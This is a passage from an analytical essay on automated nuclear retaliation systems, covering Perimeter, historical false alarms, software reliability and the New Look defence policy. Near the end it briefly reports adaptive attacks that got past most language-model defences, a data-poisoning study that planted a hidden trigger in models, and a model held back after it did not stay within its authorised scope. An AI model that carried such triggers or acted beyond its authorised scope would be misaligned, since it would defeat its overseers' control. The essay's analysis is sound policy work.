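In *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the research, respondents also read a vaguer scenario in which Putin warned NATO off without mentioning nuclear weapons. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 per cent after the vague warning, 38.5 per cent after the explicit threat and 39.1 per cent after the automated one. Mentioning nuclear weapons therefore raised their estimate by about four points and automating the launch added less than one, so a government that wanted foreign politicians to believe its threat would have gained more from making the threat explicit than from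 automating it.

### What backing down achieves

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two reasons why MPs might have given in to a threat they found no more believable. They may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated threat, because the technology is new and nobody can reason with a computer, and so chose the safer course. Or they may have thought an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters. The experiment does not show which explanation is right. If they gave in because of the excuse, the effect might fade once automated threats became familiar.

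The answers about accidents raise a harder problem. A threat gives people a reason to obey only if obeying is safer than defying it. In Study 1, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crossed the line by 12.3 points, but it also raised the perceived chance of a mistaken launch if NATO held back by over 13. Backing down therefore seemed to buy no more safety from the computer than from Putin. The MPs' average answers point the same way. Subtracting the perceived chance of a mistaken launch from the perceived chance of nuclear use after defiance gives:

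Human decision: 38.5 − 26.3 = 12.2 points

Automated decision: 39.1 − 28.2 = 10.9 points

The difference between the two results is too small to mean much, and the MPs may not have compared their answers in this way. But there is no sign that automation increased the reward for backing down.

Schwartz and Horowitz point out that fear of an accident might itself persuade a country to back down. That could happen if people thought fighting made a malfunction more likely. But someone who thinks the machine may go off whatever NATO does has a reason to want it switched off or destroyed, and giving up Estonia would not achieve either.

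### Coercion in a crisis and lasting peace

Putin's threat in the scenario was meant to protect a conquest. The proposal to rely on one trusted machine is mainly about defending the homeland, where threats are already more believable, so automation adds less. The experiments are better evidence that an aggressor might find such a machine useful than that it would make homeland defence more credible, and this gives the aggressor's neighbours a reason to fear it.

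The results also cover only the first reaction to a crisis. A government that had faced a rival's machine for twenty years might have grown used to it, or found ways to provoke the owner without triggering it. Schwartz and Horowitz leave to later research whether their results hold outside a crisis. They think automated threats might also help in longer rivalries, for example by deterring a major cyberattack, which few people would expect a human leader to answer with nuclear weapons.

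In Study 1, automating the threat did not significantly change support for military spending, opposition to nuclear disarmament or the sense that Russia was dangerous, which might seem to favour the machine as a basis for peace. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected all three to rise. They think alarm was already so high after any nuclear threat that automation could add little. Explicit nuclear threats, automated or not, did raise support for a significant increase in defence spending compared with the vague warning. The survey of MPs had no room for the question about defence spending, so it is not known how the people who vote on the budget would have answered it.

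Respondents in the experiments also didn't have to wonder whether the machine existed, because the intelligence agencies had confirmed that it did. A real machine would probably lack this advantage.

### A secret deterrent

*Dr. Strangelove* satirises this problem. The Soviet Union has switched on its doomsday machine without telling anyone, and Strangelove shouts at the Soviet ambassador that the whole point is lost "if you keep it a secret". In the dialogue a reader posted under Slashdot's *Soviets Built a Doomsday Machine; It's Still Alive*, the ambassador says that "the Premier loves surprises" and that the announcement was due at the Party Congress on Monday.

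The real Soviet government never announced Perimeter. The journalist Nicholas Thompson, quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), attributed this partly to habitual secrecy and partly to a fear that the Americans would find a way to disable the system. He thought the more interesting reason was that Perimeter was also meant to restrain Moscow itself.

The Americans, by contrast, had a system with people in it and told the Soviets about it. They kept command aircraft in the air around the clock so that someone could order a reply if the bases on the ground were destroyed. Thompson told KPBS (2009) that they disclosed this "because we wanted to deter them from striking". An aircraft is also much easier to demonstrate to a rival than a computer program, because the rival can watch it fly.

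Some people in Moscow evidently understood Strangelove's complaint. *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026) describes a memorandum by Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party's defence industry department. Belyakov complained that officials had neglected a proposal for fully automatic retaliation, under which the leaders would have switched the system to automatic mode when nuclear war seemed imminent and officially notified the enemy. The Soviet government did not adopt the proposal, which closely resembles what Lowther and McGiffin later proposed for the United States. In old age, Yarynich, one of Perimeter's builders, wondered whether the system could deter future enemies if Russia publicised it (Thompson, 2009).

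### Evidence from outside

A government that announced an automatic system would have to convince its rival that the machine could launch without a human order, that it was switched on, and that nobody could override it. A test can help only with the first, and doesn't always do so. RBC's *What Is the "Dead Hand" ("Perimeter") System and How Does It Work* describes a Soviet test in 1984. A command rocket took off from near Polotsk, in what is now Belarus, and relayed a launch order to a missile at Baikonur, in Kazakhstan. The missile then hit a range in Kamchatka. American intelligence detected two launches 40 minutes apart. Those launches could show that a rocket could relay an order, but not whether a person or a computer had given it.

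Twenty-five years later, Thompson described Perimeter to James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, who replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that," according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*. Perimeter may have been meant to frighten Washington, but it had not made much of an impression on Woolsey, even though specialists had been publishing articles about it since the early 1990s.

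Russian officials have since spoken more openly about Perimeter but have not made clear what it can do. In 2011 Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said that it existed and was on combat duty. In the remarks quoted in Adevărul's *PERIMETR, „Mâna Moartă” a Rusiei*, he explained how an order could reach cut-off launchers but not who would give it. In 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, told President Trump to remember how dangerous the "fabled 'Dead Hand'" could be, as Dagens' *Inside the secret system designed to launch nukes automatically* reports, but he did not say whether the system was on.

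The most specific claim comes from Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who helped develop Perimeter and led work on a new control component in the mid-2000s. According to Khodorkovsky, a Russian opposition figure in exile, Khalin wrote in a veterans' newspaper that Russia could now retaliate in both an "automated" mode, in which an officer makes the final decision, and an "automatic" one, in which nobody does. Khalin was in a position to know, but Russia gains if its enemies believe him. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has seen no documentary evidence that the Soviet system ever ran fully automatically.

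Journalists have found better evidence about the bunker. In *Russia Has Modernised the Perimeter Retaliatory Nuclear Strike System*, an article in the Russian government's newspaper, Yesina (2026) reports that Danish and British journalists studied public procurement documents. They found that contractors had sent large quantities of building materials to Object 1335, a site inside the Ural mountains, between 2018 and 2024. The nuclear specialist Jeffrey Lewis identified the site as a missile forces command post that controls Perimeter. The deliveries suggest that Russia is spending heavily on the bunker, but they don't show whether its crew can be bypassed.

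### The value of bluffing

If rivals cannot check whether a government has an automatic system, it can claim to have one without the risk of owning it. Schwartz and Horowitz recognise that this temptation makes honest claims harder to believe, but argue that a claim can have an effect even if rivals are not certain it is true.

A simple calculation supports them, up to a point. Suppose a rival thinks that 10 per cent of governments in a certain kind of crisis would really automate their weapons and announce it, and that half of the others would make the same announcement falsely. Out of 100 governments, 10 would be telling the truth and 45 would be lying, so the rival should believe an announcement about 18 per cent of the time. Suppose also that a real machine would launch with a probability of 0.9 and a human leader with a probability of 0.05. The chance of a launch is then:

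0.18 × 0.9 + 0.82 × 0.05 = about 0.20

Before the announcement, the rival would have put the chance that the threat would be carried out at 0.135, since there was already a 10 per cent chance that the government had a machine. So even a claim that is probably false makes the threat more believable. But if every government without a machine would claim to have one, the estimate stays at 0.135, because the announcement doesn't help the rival tell which governments have one.

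A state has more reason to bluff than to build the machine, because a successful bluff deters just as well and cannot start a war by malfunctioning. The worst outcome is a real machine that a rival believes is a bluff, because the rival may then do what the machine was built to deter and set it off. The machine in *Dr. Strangelove* is also set off, in that case because its builders kept it secret and so it deterred no one.

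*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* lists several things that might make a government's claim to have automated more convincing. A government that is losing a war might seem desperate enough to automate, and a dictator who distrusts his officers might prefer a computer. Leaders who make the claim in public stake their reputations on it, and a government that has told the truth before may be more easily believed. This last point is weak in the nuclear case because a rival can usually test such a claim only by crossing the line, which would start a nuclear war if the claim were true.

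Spies could help, as they did in the Estonian scenario. But a government that wants people to believe in its machine has a reason to let spies find evidence of one, so a stolen document would be less persuasive than usual. A spy with enough access to confirm that the machine was real might also learn how to disable it.

### Showing a rival the code

The most direct proof would be to let the rival read the program. Schwartz and Horowitz think states are highly unlikely to do this, because the rival might discover a weakness. That fear is reasonable, given the war games by Schneider and colleagues that *Out of the Loop* cites. Many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in a rival's nuclear command system did so, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with such an advantage launched a nuclear attack. Keeping the computers off the internet would not be enough to protect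 them, since the American and Israeli program Stuxnet damaged an Iranian nuclear plant whose systems were not connected to it.

Cryptography offers a partial solution. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a government could publish a digital fingerprint of its program and then prove to its rival that the program with that fingerprint contains no command to cancel a launch, while keeping the code secret. The method works best for short, exact rules. Proving that an AI system recognises a real attack would be much harder, because someone would first have to define a real attack precisely enough for a mathematical proof.

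Even a perfect proof of how a program behaves would not show a rival what the system in the owner's bunker would do. The owner might be running different software there, or might have told an officer to cut the cable to the missiles if the computer tried to launch them. In the game of chicken, this is like throwing the steering wheel out of the window while keeping a spare under the seat. Inspectors could check for different software or an override, but they would have to see the computers, cables and sensors, and so would learn what to attack. They would also have to come back often, since the owner could reconnect an override the day after they left.

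A state could more easily prove to its rival that a very simple machine would fire. Kahn's trigger needs only a few lines of code, so little could be hidden in it. Lowther and McGiffin's system would need far more code, and each safeguard against a mistaken launch would give the rival another reason to think the system might not fire.

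## Whether one system can be reliable enough

Designers need safeguards because an automatic system can fail in two opposite ways. It can fire when nobody has attacked, or fail to fire after a real attack. Making one error rarer usually makes the other more common.

Suppose a country has two sensors. Each has a 1 in 100 chance of mistaking a harmless event for an attack, and a 1 in 10 chance of missing a real one. If the sensors fail independently, the results depend on the rule the owner chooses:

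| The machine fires if | It fires at a harmless event | It misses a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor reports an attack | about 2 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Both sensors report an attack | 1 in 10,000 | 19 in 100 |

Real warning systems face the same choice. Many things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off heat like that of a missile. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, the US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) wrote that American warning satellites had to be sensitive enough to detect every launch, but not so sensitive that they overwhelmed their operators. The senators called this balance "a continuing problem".

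A retaliatory system can be set to err on the side of not firing and still deter an attack, but there is less scope to do this with a shield. Better sensors can reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, but most of the famous false alarms had causes that the designers had not expected.

### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a huge Soviet strike. Screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, also showed it. Ten fighters took off, along with the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not on board.

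According to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified records, technicians were testing software on NORAD's live computers when a simulated attack somehow passed into the regular warning display. Newspapers had reported instead that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later admitted that NORAD could not reproduce the exact failure.

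NORAD's officers thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false. They had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of money. After the alarm, the Air Force spent $16 million on a separate test centre. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Jimmy Carter that the mistake was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

A faulty 46-cent chip caused the next serious alarm. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. At 2.26 in the morning on 3 June 1980, the chip began to replace some of the zeros with 2s. Strategic Air Command's screens showed two missiles coming from submarines and, 18 seconds later, more. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines.

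Officers at Strategic Air Command telephoned NORAD, which had seen nothing. According to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because no satellite or radar had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. But the alert procedure was already under way, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

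To find the fault, NORAD ran the system again in the same configuration. On 6 June it gave another false warning of an attack, and bomber crews started their engines a second time. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with "completely different hardware and software", according to an official memo at the National Security Archive. In July the defence secretary, Harold Brown, wrote to Carter that NORAD could not get the suspected chip to fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

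Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war. In a memo that Time later quoted, Brown had assured Carter that there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" because of ambiguous computer data. But the senators also questioned whether the officers, busy looking for the source of the stray data, would have recognised a real attack that followed it.

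In the Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983, the sensor itself was at fault. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded a bunker south of Moscow where officers checked warnings from a new satellite system. Shortly after midnight, the system reported an American missile launch, then four more.

In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) reconstructed the probable cause. Soviet designers had positioned the satellite to view the American missile fields from a very low angle, so that the atmosphere would absorb reflected sunlight. But near the autumn equinox the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana lined up, and high clouds over the base probably reflected sunlight towards the satellite. The next year the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that viewed the same fields from a different direction, so that at least one satellite would have a view without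 reflections.

Petrov expected a real American attack to be massive, and decided that nobody would start one with only five missiles. Accounts differ on whether he reported the alarm as false or simply took no action. The computer may have sent the warning up the chain of command by itself, since Petrov later recalled officers calling him for more information. He could not relax until after the missiles should have landed.

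Petrov made a good decision under great pressure, but he may not have prevented a war, because several higher levels of command would still have had to assess the warning. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, argues that early warning played a rather limited role in Soviet nuclear operations, partly because the system could never detect every possible launch. General Korobushin's claim that Soviet plans relied on launching before American missiles landed suggests a larger role.

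None of these alarms proves that a machine would have started a war. A program that checked the satellites and radars directly could have rejected the alarm of June 1980, and a system like Perimeter, which waited for nuclear explosions, would have ignored all three. But programmers write such checks for faults they can imagine. Until June 1980, officers at NORAD had no display showing what their computers were sending to the other command posts.

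Congress's auditors thought NORAD could prevent a repeat of the 1979 and 1980 computer failures. They were less hopeful about sensors that misread real objects, because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions" (GAO, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, 1981).

The first Soviet warning satellites also carried a simple automatic device that blew up the satellite if it lost contact with the ground. Podvig reports that 11 of 31 satellites destroyed themselves this way before engineers removed the explosives in 1983.

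### How rarely it would have to fail

According to Hart and Goldwater, American officers met by telephone 78 times in 1979 and 69 times in the first half of 1980 to evaluate signs of a possible threat to North America. That is 147 calls in 18 months, or 98 a year. The Christian Science Monitor's *Those ICBM false alarms* called them all false alarms, which may overstate the number of mistakes, because some of the calls may have been about real Soviet test launches. Officers also dismissed 50 to 60 of these launches a year by conference call, according to an official briefing paper from the time held by the National Security Archive.

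Only four warnings in those 18 months reached the next stage, which brought in more senior officers. One was triggered by real missiles the Soviet Union had fired in an exercise. Another, in October 1979, began when a radar in Oregon misidentified a falling piece of an old rocket as a missile from a submarine. Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, took the call at four in the morning. He later said it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

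Suppose a machine had to judge 98 harmless warnings a year and wrongly launched at one in 10,000 of them. The chance of a false launch would be:

In one year: 98 ÷ 10,000 = about 1 per cent

In 50 years: 1 − 0.9999^4,900 = about 39 per cent

At 98 warnings a year, the machine could launch wrongly on no more than about one warning in a million if the owner wanted to keep the risk to 1 in 10,000 a year. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it was that reliable, the owner would need about three million realistic trials without a failure, because a machine that fails on average once in a million trials still has about a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. If the trials came at the same rate as the warnings, they would take about 30,000 years.

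A simulator running one trial a minute could finish the trials in less than six years. But they would include only the faults and enemy tricks that its designers had thought of, and a simulation was the source of the 1979 false alarm. Engineers would also keep changing the system. The one that failed in 1979 had 84 computers and over 10 million software instructions, and NORAD was planning to replace it by the late 1980s. At 98 warnings a year, ten years of service would provide fewer than a thousand real trials, and tests would have to start again with the new system.

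The same statistics apply to people. If officers judge 147 warnings without causing a launch, this shows with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about one in 50 warnings would lead to a launch. Nobody has proved that the human system is safe enough either. However, an officer who misjudged a warning could not have launched missiles alone, because other people would have had to make the same mistake.

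The machine also has to prevent more wars than it starts, which sets a limit on its error rate. Let e be the machine's rate of false launches per warning, minus the rate for people. Let a be the yearly chance of a deliberate attack without the machine, and r the share of those attacks that the machine would prevent. With 98 warnings a year, automation is worthwhile only if

98 × e < a × r

Suppose the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 a year and the machine would prevent half of all attacks. For the machine to prevent more wars than it starts, e has to be below about 1 in 200,000. If e were 1 in 10,000, the machine would start about 20 wars for every war it prevented. A country that faces a much higher risk of attack could accept a higher e, but it would still need some way to know what e was.

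### Asking the machine less often

Supporters could reply that the machine need not judge all 98 warnings a year, because the president in Lowther and McGiffin's proposal would normally leave it in manual mode. If he switched it to automatic for ten days of crisis each year, it would judge about three warnings in that time. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of a false launch over 50 years would fall from 39 per cent to a little over 1 per cent.

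This is the best way to make the numbers manageable, but it assumes that warnings are no more frequent or confusing in a crisis than at other times. Barrett gives a reason to doubt this in *False Alarms, True Dangers*, a RAND paper on accidental war between the United States and Russia. In calm times officers can take as long as they need to dismiss a minor alarm, but in a crisis any that they cannot explain before the deadline for launching has to count as serious.

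Hart and Goldwater reported 147 possible threats and 3,703 routine conferences in those 18 months, or about 98 and 2,470 a year. If officers failed to settle just 5 per cent of the routine conferences in time, there would be another 123 serious warnings a year, more than doubling the total.

Barrett treats a false indication of attack in Russia's Dead Hand system, also called Perimeter, as a separate route to accidental war. Perimeter's conditions are much harder to meet by accident than those for a single satellite warning, because they include explosions and lost contact with the leadership. But in a conventional war, bombing could cut the leaders' communications, and a single nuclear explosion caused by an accident or a third country might then look like the start of an American attack.

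A system that is off for 355 days a year also does nothing about a surprise attack on any of those days. The country could rely on it only if crises always came with enough notice to switch it on. It would still need well-protected leaders or submarines for the rest of the year, so with this safer version it would no longer be relying on a single system.

### Software that nobody can try in battle

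A missile shield is similarly hard to test. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on software for American military aircraft, resigned in June 1985 from a panel that advised SDI on its battle-management computers. He argued in a set of short essays that nobody could write software for Reagan's shield and have good reason to trust it.

His argument begins with a difference between software and most other engineering. If a bridge holds 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes, an engineer can be fairly sure that it will hold 15, because a small change in the load has a small effect. A program that works for inputs of 10 and 20 can still crash at 15. Large programs have far too many possible states to test them all, and their structure is seldom repetitive enough for a few tests to stand for the rest.

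In practice, large programs become reliable because people use them, find the faults and correct them. SDI's programmers could not do this. They would not know exactly what Soviet warheads and decoys would look like, and the Soviet Union could change them. They could never rehearse against a full attack, and a real one would be over before they could repair anything. Parnas claimed that nobody could be confident the shield would work, though he did not claim to know that it would fail.

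He concluded that a government that could not trust its shield would keep its own missiles. The Soviet Union could not safely assume that the shield would fail, so it would build more missiles to get through. The shield would then protect nobody and give both countries reasons to add weapons.

SDI's supporters replied that Parnas had attacked a bad design. The Eastport Study Group, a panel of computer scientists advising the programme, reported in December 1985 that the software was feasible if the shield did not depend on tight central control. It preferred groups of sensors and weapons that could operate largely on their own. If one group failed, the others would keep working, and engineers could test a few groups to estimate how the rest would behave.

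Solomon Buchsbaum, an executive at Bell Laboratories, cited the American telephone network as evidence that a huge system of computers could work very reliably. Critics answered that the network had been in daily use for years and did not have to work for the first time while an enemy was trying to destroy it.

Decentralisation helps against a broken satellite or a destroyed radar, but the groups may not be independent. Each would need to tell warheads from decoys, and might need tracking data from other groups to do so. If they all ran the same program, they would also share its mistakes.

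The telephone network later had this trouble. In January 1990, one of AT&T's long-distance switching computers stopped briefly and then signalled to its neighbours that it was working again. A bug in newly installed software made the neighbours stop when they received such messages at a bad moment, and their own recovery messages then stopped others. The network had more than a hundred of these computers in different cities, but they ran the same software. For nine hours, about half of the long-distance calls attempted on the network failed.

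### When every layer has the same fault

Even a small chance of such a fault matters more to a layered shield than the warheads it normally misses. If the three-layer shield that lets 8 of 1,000 warheads through also has a 5 per cent chance of a fault that disables every layer, the average becomes:

0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 1,000 = about 58

Adding a fourth layer of the same quality would lower this only to about 52, because the shared fault would make the new layer fail along with the others. Halving the chance of that fault would lower it to about 33. Spending on finding shared faults could therefore save more cities than spending on more interceptors, although the benefit would not be visible in a parade or a test flight.

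Checks on warning data can also share a fault. Barrett notes that comparing satellite and radar data catches a mistake in either one, but may not catch a fault in the computers that pass on the data, such as NORAD's faulty chip. The comparison also fails if a real event looks like an attack on both. In 1995, a Norwegian rocket launch apparently resembled a submarine-launched missile on Russian radar.

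A power cut can disable every computer in a command centre. GAO had urged NORAD since at least 1981 to protect its main computers against power cuts. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) reports that NORAD still had no uninterruptible power supply in September 1985 but expected one that November. A press report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, said NORAD's warning system was liable to raise false alarms, and also to break down and miss a real attack.

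One possible remedy is to have separate teams write different programs for the same job and use the answer that most of the programs give. This works very well if the teams make unrelated mistakes. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment that tested whether teams' mistakes are unrelated.

Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write 27 versions of a program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each version had to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification but did not cooperate. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then the researchers ran all 27 on a million more.

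Individually, the programs were quite good. Six never failed, and the worst failed in slightly less than 1 per cent of the tests. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 of the tests, when this should have happened about 126 times if their failures had been independent. In some tests, as many as eight failed. Students who had never spoken to one another had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem, such as unusual arrangements of points in the radar data.

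Defenders of the method objected that students working on a small problem did not represent professional teams with stricter procedures. Using students may have made the individual programs worse, but that does not explain why the cases they found difficult would be easy for professionals. Voting can still remove many errors, but the experiment undermines the claim that an engineer can multiply the programs' failure rates together and trust the result.

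Lowther and McGiffin's plan depends on a calculation of this kind, because they want several algorithms of different design to agree. Suppose each of three algorithms mistakes 1 harmless warning in 100 for an attack. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together once in a million harmless warnings, which is the rate worked out above. But if 1 harmless warning in 10,000 is of a kind that all three mistake for an attack, the combined error rate is about 1 in 10,000, and the chance of a false launch is back to 1 per cent a year. Testing each algorithm separately would not reveal how often they fail together.

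### AI and deliberate attack

AI models seem to share mistakes too. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 AI language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found in 2025 that models' mistakes became more alike as their accuracy improved.

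These models were answering exam questions, and software that reads infrared signals may behave differently. But competing warning programs would probably learn from many of the same recordings of missile tests, and none could learn from a recording of a full nuclear attack, because no such attack has ever happened.

The calculations so far treat errors as accidents, but an enemy would look for the one input in a million that makes the machine fail and use it on purpose. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities attacked 12 published defences meant to stop people from manipulating language models. Most of these defences had blocked nearly all the attacks their inventors tried. When the researchers adapted their methods to each defence, they got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time.

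An enemy might also tamper with a model's training data. The same month, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents were enough to put a hidden trigger in language models of very different sizes. The trigger only made the models write gibberish, but a similar one in a warning program could make it ignore a real attack. Ordinary tests would not find the trigger unless they happened to contain it.

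An attacker who gets into the computers can cause either error. A country planning a first strike would want to stop the system from responding, while a third party might want to trigger it. Barrett mentions terrorists among those who might attack warning systems through computer networks, but cites earlier work suggesting that a terrorist attack is less likely than other events to cause a false alarm.

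In July 2025, hackers used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to enter networks at the American agency that maintains the country's nuclear warheads. The US Department of Energy said very few systems were affected. SharePoint does not control missile launches, but even an isolated launch system needs updates, spare parts and people with access, and each could give attackers a way in. AI may also reduce the labour needed for attacks. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations.

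A more capable AI system might find attacks that a simpler one would miss, but it can also do things its owners never authorised. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal safety tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

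This has little bearing on the narrow tools that Lowther and McGiffin want, but it matters much more for a machine like Colossus, which has wide powers and no off switch. According to the Journal, OpenAI could test its model, see that it overstepped its limits and hold back the release. The owners of an automatic deterrent can test it in a simulated attack, but they cannot let it start a nuclear war to check that it launches only when it should.

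## Whether ordinary armed forces can then be cut

Suppose a country trusted its automated deterrent anyway, and no rival dared to attack its homeland. The proposal's third claim is that the country could then cut its other forces. No country has tried this with an automated deterrent. The closest precedent is the New Look, President Eisenhower's defence policy of 1953, which relied on nuclear weapons under human command to hold down other defence spending.

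### The New Look

Eisenhower took office during the Korean War, which ended in a truce in July 1953. The government had run a deficit of $9.4 billion that year, and he feared that decades of high military spending would damage the economy it was supposed to protect. In October he approved NSC 162/2, a secret statement in which the National Security Council (1953) emphasised a capacity for "massive retaliatory damage". If war came, the United States would consider nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". Its allies would supply most of the ground troops for local wars.

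The Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, explained the policy in public the following January. In *The Evolution of Foreign Policy*, Dulles (1954) said that a country that met every attack locally had to be ready to fight in the Arctic and the tropics, by land, sea and air, with old weapons and new ones. If it relied mainly on retaliating where and how it chose, it could get "more basic security at less cost".

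Neither text went as far as the proposal for a single trusted machine. Dulles said local defence would always be important. The Council wanted American and allied troops ready to move quickly against a local attack. American troops abroad also reassured allies in a way that bombers based in the United States could not, and the Council warned that a major withdrawal from Europe or the Far East would look like a loss of interest and seriously weaken the alliance.

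The personnel and spending figures below come from the US Census Bureau's *National Defense and Veterans*, and the weapons figures come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. Spending figures are for fiscal years and are not adjusted for inflation.

| Year | All service personnel | Army | Defence spending | Share of GDP | Nuclear weapons |
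|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 3,555,000 | 1,534,000 | $52.8 billion | 14.2% | 1,169 |
| 1954 | 3,302,000 | 1,405,000 | $49.3 billion | 13.0% | 1,703 |
| 1955 | 2,935,000 | 1,109,000 | $42.7 billion | 10.8% | 2,422 |
| 1956 | 2,806,000 | 1,026,000 | $42.5 billion | 9.9% | 3,692 |
| 1957 | 2,795,000 | 998,000 | $45.4 billion | 10.1% | 5,543 |
| 1958 | 2,600,000 | 899,000 | $46.8 billion | 10.2% | 7,345 |
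| 1959 | 2,504,000 | 862,000 | $49.0 billion | 10.0% | 12,298 |
| 1960 | 2,475,000 | 873,000 | $48.1 billion | 9.3% | 18,638 |
| 1961 | 2,483,000 | 859,000 | $49.6 billion | 9.3% | 22,229 |

The Army shrank by 44 per cent in eight years, while the Air Force, which flew the bombers, lost only 16 per cent of its people. The number of nuclear weapons rose nineteenfold. The Army had 20 divisions in 1953 and 15 in 1958, according to the Office of the Chief of Military History's *The Army and the New Look*. It had 14 by the time Eisenhower left office in January 1961, according to The Strategy Bridge's *Marketing Land Power*.

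The savings were smaller than the cuts. Spending had fallen by a fifth by 1956, but by 1961 it had risen to only 6 per cent below its 1953 level. Its share of GDP fell mainly because the economy grew. The Office of the Chief of Military History attributes much of the expense to aircraft and missile systems that became obsolete almost as soon as the services bought them, and that needed highly trained people to run them. An automated deterrent would probably have similar costs, because its owner would have to keep improving it against an enemy who was studying it.

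It is also unclear how many of the cuts the deterrent made possible. The country was at war in 1953, and armies usually shrink when wars end. Even after Eisenhower's cuts, the Army was 45 per cent larger than in 1950, just before the Korean War, when it had 593,000 soldiers. All five divisions that disappeared by 1958 came from the Far East, where the fighting had stopped, while the five in Europe, facing the main Soviet forces, stayed.

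### Disaster or retreat

William Kaufmann, a political scientist at Princeton, made the best-known objection in his 1954 essay "The Requirements of Deterrence". If the communist powers attacked somewhere minor, the United States would have to start a nuclear war over it or back down, and backing down would make its next threat harder to believe. General Maxwell Taylor, the Army's chief of staff from 1955 to 1959, repeated the argument in *The Uncertain Trumpet* (1960) and called for a "flexible response", meaning forces able to fight at whatever level an attack required.

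Taylor's predecessor, General Matthew Ridgway, had expected this problem to get worse. When he retired in June 1955, he warned that once neither side had a nuclear advantage, the Soviet Union could create situations in which nuclear weapons were no use, and the United States would have to meet them with whatever was left over from its preparations for general war. Ridgway and Taylor had both led the Army, which was losing the most money and people, so they had an interest in making this argument. But NSC 162/2 had said much the same. It said that as general war became more devastating for both sides, the threat of it "becomes less available as a sanction against local aggression". In the deterrence inequality given earlier, this means the chance of retaliation for a small attack could fall even while the arsenal grew.

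Events in the 1950s supported arguments both for and against cutting ordinary forces. In 1954 the United States sent supplies to the French in Indochina but refused to send troops or bomb the forces besieging them at Dien Bien Phu. In 1958 it landed more than 14,000 soldiers and marines in Lebanon, and its warships escorted supply ships to islands off the Chinese coast that Chinese guns were shelling. Nuclear weapons could not have done either job, but the reduced forces managed both, and the United States did not fight another war while Eisenhower was president.

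John F. Kennedy agreed with Taylor and brought him back as an adviser. In July 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, he asked Congress for an Army of about a million and said he wanted a wider choice than humiliation or all-out nuclear war. By 1962 the Army had grown by 24 per cent, to 1,066,000. Some of these soldiers were reservists who soon went home, but the Army still had about 110,000 more soldiers in 1965 than in 1961. The nuclear arsenal also kept growing, to a peak of 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013).

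Supporters of flexible response tended to play down the risk that a president with more soldiers could fight wars he might otherwise have avoided. By 1968, with the war in Vietnam at its height, the American armed forces had 3,546,000 people, almost exactly as many as in 1953. Eisenhower's decision to stay out of Indochina in 1954 is weak evidence that a smaller army prevents wars. He still had 1.4 million soldiers that year, and the official history gives other reasons for the decision: allies would not help, and Americans did not want another war in Asia so soon after Korea.

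Automation would not have resolved Kaufmann's dilemma for Eisenhower, because a machine can make retaliation certain only for the acts listed in its rules. If the rules had covered the Chinese islands, an artillery battery could have started a nuclear war; otherwise, he would still have needed the warships. Kahn reached the same conclusion about his Doomsday Machine.

### The stability-instability paradox

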